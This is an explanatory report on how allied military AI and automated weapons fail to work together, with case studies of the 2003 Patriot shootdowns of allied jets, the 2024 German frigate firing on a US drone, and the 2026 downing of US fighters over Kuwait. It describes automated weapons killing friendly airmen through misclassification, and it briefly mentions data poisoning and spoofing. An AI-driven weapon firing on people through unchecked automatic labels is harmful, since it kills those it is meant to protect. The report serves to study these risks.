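# Accidents and escalation when allied military AI systems do not work together

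## What allied military AI systems must share, and how a failure could lead to war

Interoperability is the ability of different forces and their systems to exchange information and act together safely. NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, has worked on it since it was founded in 1949, largely through agreements on common standards for equipment and procedures. In *Technology and Trust*, Posey and Stenzel (2024) found 1,149 such agreements on the website of NATO's standardisation office.

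Allied countries are building military artificial intelligence (AI) separately, with different data, models, networks and rules for using force, which adds to the work of making their systems operate together. They are also adopting AI at different speeds. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), a brief from ICDS, an Estonian defence institute, describes adoption among the alliance's European members as uneven. Researchers and officials have warned that developing these systems separately could cause accidents, give adversaries weaknesses to exploit and turn a local error into a wider conflict. The warning applies to any coalition of states that fight or patrol together, whether or not a treaty binds them.

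### What military AI does in a coalition

Much of the work is labelling detected objects, for example as enemy tanks or friendly vehicles. Software that does this is called a target classifier. The developers of Ukraine's battlefield system Delta, for example, added automated target recognition while units were using it in combat, as the political scientist Sarah Kreps recounts in *AI on the Frontline* (2025). Other software merges data from many sensors into one view. Allied forces used one such tool, ConductorOS, in live-fire, amphibious and air operations during the multinational exercise Talisman Sabre 2025.

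A decision-support system gathers and ranks information or proposes actions, and leaves the decision to people. NATO's is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes and all 32 members can use, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*. AI also steers drones. In September 2026, Amir reported that a Swedish drone had picked its own target and struck it with the help of a map that people had drawn (*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action.

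These jobs use one another's output. A wrong label enters the merged view, the decision-support system ranks it, and a commander or a drone acts on it. In a coalition, each of those steps may run on a different country's software.

### Four things that allies must match

Posey and Stenzel divide interoperability into technical, procedural, informational and human dimensions, and they put most weight on the human one, the trust that soldiers build by training together. Officers who trust each other can sort out a confusing message over the radio, but drones can do so only if an engineer has foreseen the confusion. For AI, it is therefore more useful to divide interoperability by what allies must settle in advance: connections, the meaning and reliability of data, the behaviour of autonomous systems, and the authority to use force.

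**Connections and message formats.** Allies still fail to share data between their systems. During NATO exercises in Estonia in May 2026, British and French soldiers carried phones with maps of their own country's positions. They could not see each other's positions or data from an Estonian radar scanning for hostile drones, so they could not easily work out who was best placed to shoot one down (Associated Press, *For NATO's new data sharing system the biggest hurdle is politics*, ABC News, 2026). The same article reports that Italian and American troops had the same phones and software but could not exchange positions because their forces did not share the data. Allies therefore need permission to share data as well as a technical connection. *Destroying 9 million drones a year* (Cazalet, 2026) describes NATO's work on the technical connection in Latvia that October, in trials that linked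 networks, a shared targeting picture and counter-drone weapons into one chain.

**The meaning and reliability of data.** Posey and Stenzel want common standards for the format, vocabulary and measurements of the data that allies feed to AI. Such standards are necessary, but a receiver also needs to know how far to trust a message. A classifier usually attaches a confidence score to its label. Suppose two allies each send the message "tank, 90 per cent". One ally's software is right nine times in ten when it gives that score. The other ally trained its software on desert images and is now using it over snowy forest, where labels with that score are right six times in ten. A receiver who trusts both messages equally will be wrong four times as often with the desert-trained software. Kreps writes that NATO officials at the Sigonella air station in Italy have acknowledged that member states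 also apply different confidence thresholds and operational rules to their AI systems.

Allied autonomous systems need shared rules for how they act around each other. If two drones converge on one target, for example, they need a rule for which gives way and what to do if they label the target differently. Human crews learn such rules in training. *Lessons in Learning* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes interface standards, which cover how machines communicate, from behavioural standards, which cover how they act around each other, such as how they keep out of each other's path and line of fire. Existing technical standards deal mainly with interfaces, so drones could exchange target labels without difficulty and still have no common way to choose a course of action.

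**The authority to use force.** Every state has rules of engagement, which tell its forces when they may use force, and an authority threshold, which is the degree of human approval it requires before a system may attack. NATO's standard for drone control lets one country's ground station give tasks to another country's aircraft. Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer* points out that neither that standard nor the alliance's networking framework determines whose national limits apply when the aircraft is about to strike. Oktenli (2026) makes the same criticism in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, but holds that NATO has largely succeeded in getting the machines to work together. The scene in Estonia suggests that this overstates NATO's success. The allies are also moving apart on authority. The German Marshall Fund (GMF, 2026) notes that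 the United States and its allies have no foundational standard for military AI and that their views on its role in targeting have diverged.

Kreps gives a small example of systems that are connected but share little else. Two allied teams receive the same surveillance feed, but their AI tools have different default settings. One team fires as soon as the system recommends it, while the other waits for a person to review the recommendation. The teams differ on whether the system's output is enough evidence to act on and how much human approval a strike needs, and they have no rule for what one does while the other deliberates. The harms Kreps expects are far short of war: a delayed strike, duplicated surveillance and wasted fuel, and, in faster fighting, missed targets or needless exposure of friendly troops.

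### Telling friend from enemy

The accident allies fear most is friendly fire, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. Two tools are supposed to prevent it in the air, and both are much older than modern AI.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query and coded reply by which an aircraft shows that it is friendly. A radar station, ship or fighter sends the query, and a transponder on the aircraft answers it. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply does not prove that it is hostile. The transponder may have failed, the crew may have switched it off or loaded an expired code, or jamming (drowning out a radio signal) may have hidden the answer. How strongly a missing reply suggests an enemy depends on the share of aircraft in the area that are hostile. If 95 of 100 aircraft are friendly and one friendly transponder in twenty fails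 to answer, about five friendly aircraft will be silent, along with the five hostile ones. A gunner who fires at every silent aircraft will then hit a friend about half the time. This is a problem for a coalition that controls the air, because nearly all the aircraft flying are its own.

The air picture is the shared record of what is flying where, and whose it is. Each entry, or track, has a position, a course and a label such as friendly, hostile or unknown. Operators and software build the picture from radar, identification friend or foe (IFF) replies, flight plans and reports from other units. If two radars report slightly different positions for one aircraft, the picture can show two tracks. A unit outside the network may see an unknown aircraft where everyone else sees an ally. AI adds a further difficulty because labels are easier to share than the evidence for them. If one country's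 classifier marks a track as hostile, an operator in another country may see the label but not the image or score behind it.

### From an accident to a war

Strategists distinguish two ways a conflict can grow without anyone wanting a larger war. Accidental escalation starts from an act that nobody in authority intended. For example, a coalition drone might mistake a border post for a missile launcher and destroy it, leading the neighbouring state to retaliate. Inadvertent escalation starts from a deliberate act that crosses a line that one side did not know the other had drawn. Commanders might jam a radar near the border, thinking it a mild step, while the neighbour sees the loss of that radar as the start of an attack. Making allied systems more compatible might prevent the drone strike, but it would not prevent the mistake about the radar, which comes from not knowing how the adversary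 would interpret the jamming.

The claim that allied AI systems could lead to war if they do not work together has three steps, each of which needs its own evidence: separate systems cause an accident, an adversary exploits the gaps between them, and someone misreads the result or responds with force.

To show that a mismatch between allied systems caused an accident, an investigation would have to trace the harm to that mismatch and find that matched systems would probably have prevented it. Many accidents would fail that test. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the automated air-defence system Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 civilians. According to Kreps's summary, investigators concluded that the system had performed as designed and that its operators misread ambiguous signals under stress. A crew can make that error even when no ally is involved.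 A fair count would also have to include the accidents that AI prevents, because the technology may lower the rate at which forces misidentify targets, according to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center.

An adversary could exploit allied AI systems, but it is hard to show that the separation between those systems is the cause. Adversaries can jam signals, replace them with false ones (spoofing), or corrupt the data from which an AI system learns so that it later errs (data poisoning), but all of these also work against a single national force. Evidence for the claim would be an attack that succeeded because allies differed, such as one that entered through the least protected member and misled the rest. Such evidence may be slow to appear. In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study by the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, with the office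 of NATO's chief scientist, Kunertova (2026) warns that as AI-enabled systems grow more complex, foreign interference becomes difficult to tell from a system failure.

The difficulty of telling a malfunction from sabotage also matters for escalation, because a government that mistakes a malfunction for sabotage may want to punish someone. Evidence on escalation would cover what leaders believed had happened, how long they had to find out, and why they struck back or held off. Accounts of how these accidents lead to war also tend to skip a step. When one ally shoots down another's aircraft, the ally that was hit has little reason to start a war over it. For the conflict to widen, the error has to kill the adversary's people or a third state's, or allies have to blame the adversary for their own mistake, or the adversary has to see the confusion as a chance to attack. An error that hits the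 adversary directly can widen the conflict without anyone exploiting it, so the three links do not always form a single chain.

Kunertova's study gives some reason for calm. It finds that military AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability, though it leaves more room for human error and miscalculation, and that escalation will still depend more on damage and casualties than on whether a system uses AI. When participants in the study's workshop considered a hypothetical attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones, they most favored diplomacy and electronic warfare, ahead of physical strikes. But they were experts meeting in Washington, with no casualties or time pressure, so their restraint is weak evidence of what ministers would do.

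### Where the claim comes from

Concern about whether allied military AI systems can work together predates the present wave of AI. *Insights for the Third Offset*, a study of autonomy by the American defence research organisation CNA, found that the US military's existing interoperability problems could be even worse for autonomous systems. In December 2018, Martin Dufour asked in a NATO Defense College brief whether AI would challenge interoperability in the alliance. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chartered by Congress, later warned that military coalitions would become less effective unless the United States and its allies coordinated their AI early and often.

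In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) quoted that warning and gave an argument for it. Lin-Greenberg wrote that scholars had neglected the subject, with Dufour's brief the one exception. Allies already differ in their equipment, interests and appetite for risk, and Lin-Greenberg examined how AI affects each of these differences.

Some allies will have military AI and others will not, and those with it may end up doing most of the fighting. Lin-Greenberg cites the 1999 air war over Kosovo as a precedent. Many NATO members had few precision-guided weapons or lacked the training to use them, so a handful of states carried out the campaign. Money only partly explains such gaps. In one survey, 74 per cent of South Koreans and 72 per cent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. A government that faces such opposition may refuse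 to let an ally use these weapons on its soil.

Reluctance to share data is a second obstacle, and AI makes it worse. Allies have usually exchanged finished intelligence, such as briefings that don't reveal how the information was collected. Training a classifier may require raw images and intercepted signals in bulk, along with technical details that expose what a country's sensors can and cannot do. States also fear what a partner will do with the material. Lin-Greenberg notes that Turkey may have used intelligence from the campaign against Islamic State to attack Kurdish forces in Syria. Even a willing ally has to find the data, move it off a classified network and reformat it, and the US military struggles to do that among its own services.

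AI also gives allies less time to consult. In an American exercise that Lin-Greenberg describes, a space sensor detected a simulated enemy ship, the network sent another platform to identify it, and software picked the best-placed weapon and passed the targeting data to a destroyer. One country can decide whether to fire at that pace, but several governments that must first agree may still be talking when the target moves. National leaders would face the same pressure if AI detected a rival's mobile missiles preparing to leave their garrisons.

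Lin-Greenberg's last main point concerns unequal trust in AI among allies. If one ally's commanders trust an AI system and another's do not, they will disagree about what is happening as well as about what to do. The supporting evidence is a 2018 poll in which 13 per cent of respondents in Japan, 21 per cent in Canada, 25 per cent in the United States and 43 per cent in Turkey said they trusted AI. The poll is now eight years old and measured the public's trust in AI in general, so it is weak evidence of how an air-defence officer would treat a particular classifier after a month of training with it.

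Lin-Greenberg adds that an adversary could poison shared data or forge a commander's orders. But the article mostly predicts a coalition that acts slowly, unevenly or not at all, which is a different failure from shooting the wrong aircraft. Lin-Greenberg also considers these obstacles old problems that AI may intensify but that allies can overcome.

The Commission's final report followed in 2021. Its chapter summary, NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, states that "uneven adoption of AI will threaten interoperability" and the political cohesion of American alliances. The footnote to that sentence cites Lin-Greenberg, who had cited the Commission. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also drew on the Commission when it urged allies to cooperate more on testing AI, a neglected part of their joint work. These sources agree, but they should not count as several independent findings because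 they share one line of reasoning, which is based on the history of alliances and expectations about the technology.

Wasser and Wallin (2025), in *Build Allied AI or Risk Fighting Alone*, a commentary for *Foreign Policy* that CNAS summarised, argued that allies should lay the foundations of interoperability before a war begins, while each country is still building its own arsenal. *Lessons in Learning*, which CNAS published three months later, treated friendly fire as one of the main dangers. It warned that without working communications, human operators might not know that their drones were about to attack friendly troops. But that study is about the US Department of Defense, whose systems fail to cooperate because different services and manufacturers built them. If the danger exists inside a single military, national separation cannot be its only cause. Separation probably does make the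 problem harder to fix, since allies have no common superior who can order their engineers to agree.

None of these works rests on an actual accident between allied AI systems, and a search of news reports found no public case of one. The search was not exhaustive, and militaries keep many mishaps secret. The nearest cases involve older automation, poor coordination or both. In February 2024 a German frigate in the Red Sea fired two interceptor missiles at an American MQ-9 drone, and both missed (Sprenger, *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*, 2024). A deadlier precedent dates from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. A CNAS study of the Patriot's record attributes those losses to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

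## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 within two weeks of the start of the invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American fighter attacked a Patriot battery. British and American boards investigated, and their findings are among the best public evidence of how an automated weapon comes to attack its own side.

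A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers watch what the radar detects. Several batteries report to a battalion headquarters. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 60 batteries in the war, 22 of them from four allied countries. Their task was to stop ballistic missiles. They engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and definitely stopped eight and probably stopped the ninth. They had no orders to defend against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

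### The three incidents

The first aircraft lost was a Royal Air Force Tornado, which was following another Tornado back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It was shot down at 23:48 GMT on 22 March (02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait), according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the board of inquiry's findings. The pilot had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the Tornado displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, received no reply and launched. The Patriot missile killed Flight Lieutenants Kevin Barry Main and David Rhys Williams.

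On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to a US Central Command announcement reported at the time in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. According to the Defense Science Board, the pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one. Coalition pilots had also come to fear their own side's Patriots. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes an account of aircrews who swerved, dropped radar decoys and radioed surveillance planes to make a Patriot break its lock. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the battery's crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left the system on automatic, which the Defense Science Board's summary does not mention.

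The third incident killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying one of two US Navy F/A-18s back to the carrier Kitty Hawk on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, detected the same object and concluded it was the target. Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

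John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, gives a different account in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. On 2 April the system displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

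The two accounts disagree about whether anyone ordered a launch, and about whether the radars had mistaken the jet for a missile or were showing something that was not there. The dispute may never be settled. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a Texas television reporter who lived with the battalion before the invasion, reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

### How a Tornado matched the rules for a missile

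Patriot's software classified objects by fixed rules that engineers had written. The radar measured where an object was and how it moved, and the computer compared that flight profile with stored criteria for each kind of threat. The software also treated the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a hostile missile. Once an object met the criteria for a threat, the symbol for that threat appeared on the crew's screen.

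The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world. An object could meet them by flying fast, losing height and heading for the radar, all of which a jet may do when landing near a battery. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the accident, describes the Tornado as making a combat landing, in which a pilot stays high until close to the runway and then dives. The British board thought the Army should have narrowed the criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the battery's crew had held fire, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have relabelled it.

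An encrypted IFF reply, known as Mode 4, would have prevented the launch. The ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it replied to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a failed power supply. Some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the airmen did not know they should follow the procedures for an aircraft without IFF.

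Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, which the battery had not loaded. The board judged that the missing codes made the accident more likely. But loading them would have made no difference if the power failure had disabled the Tornado's whole transponder.

The battery could not easily check its conclusion with others because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached battalion headquarters by radio relay through a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links. Without a data link of their own, they could not see what other radars had identified, including those on surveillance aircraft. The link would normally have carried the Mode 1 codes too, so without it the crew had to obtain them some other way and type them in.

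McCarthy argues that the voice relay was too slow for the crew to ask about a missile that seemed about to hit them. Headquarters could have used the relay earlier to pass on narrower criteria for Iraq, but did not. The British board thought that a crew with the wider air picture would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. It also faulted the planners for setting return routes without allowing for the positions of the Patriot batteries and the range of their missiles.

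### Automatic mode and the time to decide

Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s that was meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft do not fly there, and a single missed warhead could destroy a city, so it made sense to let a computer control the firing. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and an object's identity is often unclear. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews began to use it in combat in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for people to carry out each step themselves.

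Sources disagree on how long the crew had to decide about the Tornado. The British board put it at about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report on how the Army had fitted the system to its operators, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. A well-trained crew with a minute might have questioned the label or waited for the track to change, but with ten seconds they could have done little except accept the label or refuse to fire.

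In the F/A-18 shootdown, the crew had even less opportunity to check the target. A display of its flight data would have shown whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but Riggs's sources said that the interceptors had left the launchers before anyone could open the display.

### Why a low error rate still killed people

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the 30 days of the war. The Defense Science Board reasoned that, with 60 Patriot units on the ground, the number of times a unit might have observed a friendly aircraft ran into the millions. The expected number of shootdowns is the number of observations multiplied by the chance that each one ends in a mistaken launch. If there were two million observations and a one-in-a-million chance, the coalition should have expected to lose two aircraft, which is the number it lost. A trial with a thousand friendly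 flights would almost certainly have produced no shootdowns.

That figure of one in a million is only an illustration, and it describes the software and the soldiers together. The software alone made errors far more often. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks. Before the invasion, Riggs was also present when a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into a command post shouting at soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down an F-18. People caught most of the errors, which kept the number of deaths low but also made the system look more reliable than it was.

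Hawley's 2007 report measures mistakes as a share of the targets fired on, which makes Patriot look much worse. American units fired on 11 targets in the war, and two were friendly, an error rate of 18 per cent. Both measures are correct. Only about one flight in 20,000 ended in a shootdown, but real targets were so rare that two mistakes made up a large share of the total. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every Iraqi missile engaged. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had still made only two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2 per cent. Automatic operation suited a missile attack that heavy, but the Defense Science Board concluded that it was a poor match for the war the Army fought.

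### Hawley's case against the crews' training

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory to explain the shootdowns. He described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" and wanted to know how crews could stay alert for that minute.

Hawley's explanation begins with the designers, who automated most of the work and left operators to deal with whatever the software could not handle, without finding out what that would be or whether people could do it. Tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. The Army did not fully fix the problem or teach crews about it, because developers assumed, without testing this, that operators would catch the errors. The Army regarded the 1991 war as a triumph for Patriot. Afterwards it shortened training, put less experienced soldiers in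 the control stations and encouraged a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

Training consisted largely of drills, in which soldiers practised a set sequence until they could do it quickly. But an operator who supervises automation has to notice when the machine is wrong, which requires practice with confusing cases and some understanding of how the software reaches its conclusions. Without this preparation, Hawley argues, a crew adds nothing, and the system is in effect fully automatic whatever mode it is in. Hawley doesn't blame the soldiers, who did as they had been taught. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who ordered the launchers readied, which Hawley thought unjust. Central Command decided against any punishment.

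Hawley had warned the Army about these problems in 1992, so the shootdowns vindicated him. The British board had no earlier position to defend, but it also found that the Army trained crews to trust the system and gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusion.

### Over-trust or missing connections?

The missing connections explain the loss of the Tornado at least as much as the Patriot crew's trust in the software does. A working data link would probably have shown the crew a friendly aircraft. If Hawley's figure of ten seconds is right, even a better-trained crew would have had little time to act on its doubts, but if the British figure is right, a more sceptical crew might have saved the Tornado without a link. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame and listed several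 contributory factors (Caplin 2004). That seems fair, since a working IFF, a data link or a short delay might each have been enough to prevent the shootdown.

The F/A-18 shootdown is much harder to blame on missing connections. Two batteries and their command centre were in contact, which made things worse because each took the others' reports as confirmation. They were all using the same kind of radar and the same software, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault disables or misleads every system that shares the faulty part. A link helps most when it brings in a different kind of evidence, such as a flight plan or an identification from a surveillance aircraft.

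Two other incidents support Hawley. According to Riggs's sources, a battery about 100 miles to the south saw White's companion aircraft turn into a missile on its screen and received orders to launch. Its officers had more time, checked the flight data and held fire. The next day, the battery that had killed White lost contact with the command centre and then saw fifteen missiles on its screen at once. The crew had authority to shoot but held fire because they no longer trusted the system. Sources believed that the fifteen tracks were friendly aircraft. The battery had therefore fired on a friendly aircraft while connected to the command centre, but held fire without that connection. This account rests on anonymous sources, and the crew became suspicious only after White's death, but it suggests that more data would not have been enough without people prepared to doubt the data.

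Some of the communication failures were between people. An Army report that Riggs cites found that a Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, and that nobody had warned the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines. White's father complained that nobody had told the pilots either.

The Patriot cases are only limited evidence that separate national systems cause accidents. Only the Tornado shootdown involved two countries, and the broken link in that case was between an American battery and its American headquarters. The clearest failure of coordination across the coalition was in route planning, which was as much a failure between air and land commands as between allies. The F-16 and F/A-18 incidents involved only American aircraft and American batteries. None of the incidents widened the war. Britain and the United States shared evidence, and the British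 board thanked the US Army for its help. The American investigation found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### What carries over to systems that learn

The shootdowns show that a weapon can act with considerable autonomy without machine learning, which Patriot did not use. They were therefore not failures of AI in the modern sense. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists Patriot among weapons that have had autonomous functions for decades.

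The arithmetic of rare errors applies to any classifier, as does the danger of treating agreement between copies of one system as independent confirmation. A classifier trained in the desert and used over snow poses a problem similar to Patriot's broad missile criteria. Operators may over-trust a learned system more if it is right more often, because they will see fewer of the mistakes that would make them cautious. CNA (2018) argues from other battlefield cases that human control over the final decision to fire is too narrow a safeguard. The Tornado shootdown supports this, since the Patriot crew made that decision based on a wrong label.

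A fault like Patriot's would be harder to find and fix in a learned classifier. The British board could look at Patriot's criteria, see why a descending Tornado met them and recommend tighter ones. A learned classifier has no such list of rules, so investigators would have to run repeated tests to work out what had caused the error, and engineers would have to retrain and retest it. However, a learned classifier might tell a jet from a missile more reliably by using details that Patriot's rules left out.

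### What changed afterwards

The first fix, keeping launchers on standby, failed within days. After White's death the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence. Every launch needed the Air Force's specific approval, and ballistic missiles usually arrive too fast for that. Hawley says the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

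The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. By May 2004 the RAF was making these changes. The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to repair Mode 4, which had also performed badly in many exercises, and to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft. It also called for more control for Patriot's operators and better links between air-defence systems.

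The Army rewrote Patriot's software and developed a larger coordination centre for battalion headquarters, so that two soldiers in a truck would no longer have to decide alone whether to fire. It also added cases like the 2003 shootdowns to its training and taught operators to question the system's labels. But when the Army tested the new software in about 2006, Hawley's team saw simulated friendly-fire incidents like the real ones far too often. Eleven years later, Hawley reported that training was not much longer, soldiers still moved on before they became expert, and the same errors still appeared in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

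## Friendly fire over the Red Sea and Kuwait, 2024 to 2026

Between February 2024 and December 2026, American and partner forces in the Middle East fired on friendly aircraft at least four times. A German frigate fired at an American drone over the Red Sea, and Kuwaiti forces shot down three American fighters over Kuwait. The other two incidents involved only US forces. A Navy cruiser shot down a Navy jet, and an American aircraft brought down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. If separate national systems are an important cause of such accidents, the incidents between allies should have causes that the incidents within one force lack.

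### The German frigate and the American drone

In early 2024 two naval missions were protecting merchant ships in the Red Sea from the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls part of Yemen. The United States led Operation Prosperity Guardian, and the European Union had just launched Operation Aspides under a separate chain of command. France had said it would not operate under American command, and such strains may have encouraged the EU to set up its own mission, according to TWZ's *German Frigate Mistakenly Fires On MQ-9, Downs Two Houthi Drones*. The EU mission itself had little central control at first. France, Spain and Italy were still directing their ships from their own capitals, according to *"Hesse" on fire* (2024), an article in the German naval magazine marineforum.

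The frigate Hessen joined Aspides within days of the German parliament's approval. Soon afterwards its radar picked up a drone that the crew could not identify. Their calls went unanswered, and they received no IFF reply because the drone's transponder was off. Asking allied forces whether it was theirs did not settle the matter. The commander, who had 15 merchant ships in the area to protect, classed the drone as hostile and fired two long-range missiles, according to B2's *German dumpling in the Red Sea. An American drone targeted* (2024). Both missed the drone, an American MQ-9 Reaper, which continued its mission.

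Accounts of the failed query differ. The Maritime Executive's *German Navy Tried to Shoot Down an American Drone* quotes a German defence ministry spokesman as saying that communication with allied operators "didn't work". DW's *Red Sea crisis* (2024), drawing on German military officials, leaves open whether the allies gave no answer or a negative one. If nobody answered, the two missions lacked a working channel between them, and a liaison officer might have been enough to fix that. If an American officer replied that the drone was not American, the channel worked but the officer had incomplete information, and a faster connection would not have corrected the answer.

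An American officer might not have known about the drone because of its mission, which sources also disagree about. A US official said it was flying for Prosperity Guardian, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *German Navy Mistakenly Fires Missiles at USAF MQ-9 Over Red Sea*. The German magazine Der Spiegel, as summarised by TWZ, said it was part of a separate counter-terrorism operation. marineforum hints that it was working for "another agency" and that the command the Germans asked may not have been meant to know. marineforum also says that in some operations American ships withhold their data-link picture from allies outside the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

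Sources also disagree on the date. A briefing to the German parliament gives 24 February, while marineforum, which quotes the briefing, gives the night of the 25th. B2 and TWZ give the 26th, as did a US official who spoke to Task & Purpose. Other US officials told Sprenger and Air & Space Forces Magazine that it was the 27th. Time zones could explain only one day of this three-day range.

The head of the German navy, Vice Admiral Jan Christian Kaack, said that the crew had followed the agreed procedure and that he would have done the same. If he is right, the procedure was weak, because it treated the lack of a transponder signal and the lack of an answer from allies as separate signs of an enemy. If the drone's operators were hiding its mission from other commands, secrecy would explain both, and the lack of an answer would have added very little evidence.

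The drone's movements also gave some reason to wait. It was flying at less than 500 kilometres an hour and passing the ship rather than heading for it, according to marineforum. At that speed, an aircraft needs at least 12 minutes to cover 100 kilometres. The crew may have had less time, because the German navy has not published the range at which the Hessen fired and a merchant ship may have been much closer to the drone. Houthi attack drones are also slow. The Hessen shot down two of them on 27 February, according to EUNAVFOR Aspides' *Warship shot down 2 UAVs*, so one of the first three aircraft it fired on was friendly.

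None of these accounts mentions AI. The Hessen's radars and combat system are late-1990s technology, and German officials describe people working through a checklist. The drone survived because one of the ship's radar systems had a fault, which the crew quickly repaired. B2 points out that the same fault could have been disastrous if the drone had been hostile.

### Three American fighters over Kuwait

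The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Kuwait and other Gulf states. Three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down in Kuwait at 7:03 a.m. local time on 2 March. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced the same day that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot them down during active combat. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), all six crew members ejected and were in stable condition, Kuwait had acknowledged the incident, and the cause was under investigation.

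CENTCOM did not say what had fired on the US jets. Within two days, people familiar with the incident were blaming a fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* that investigators no longer considered fire from the ground the leading theory. The Wall Street Journal, citing three sources, reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had launched three missiles and hit all three jets. TWZ repeated that report in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) but could not confirm it.

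Some of the physical evidence is consistent with a fighter having shot down the F-15s. Video that appears to show one of them falling reveals damage at the tail. A former US Air Force fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the survival of all six crew members suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on anonymous sources and early reports, and CENTCOM declined to comment on it. Neither government appears to have published findings from an inquiry by early December 2026. Later coverage has focused on the crews, not the cause. For example, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026) reported that a surface-to-air missile hit a jet flown by one of the same pilots over Iran about a month later.

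It is not publicly known whether the F-15s had their IFF switched on. Separate chance failures in all three aircraft are unlikely. If one transponder in twenty fails to answer, and the failures are independent, all three will be silent only once in 8,000 times. A shared cause is more likely. The crews might have switched their transponders off or loaded the same wrong code, or Kuwaiti equipment might have failed to send the query or read the replies. Operators may also have never sent a query, or seen a friendly reply and ignored it.

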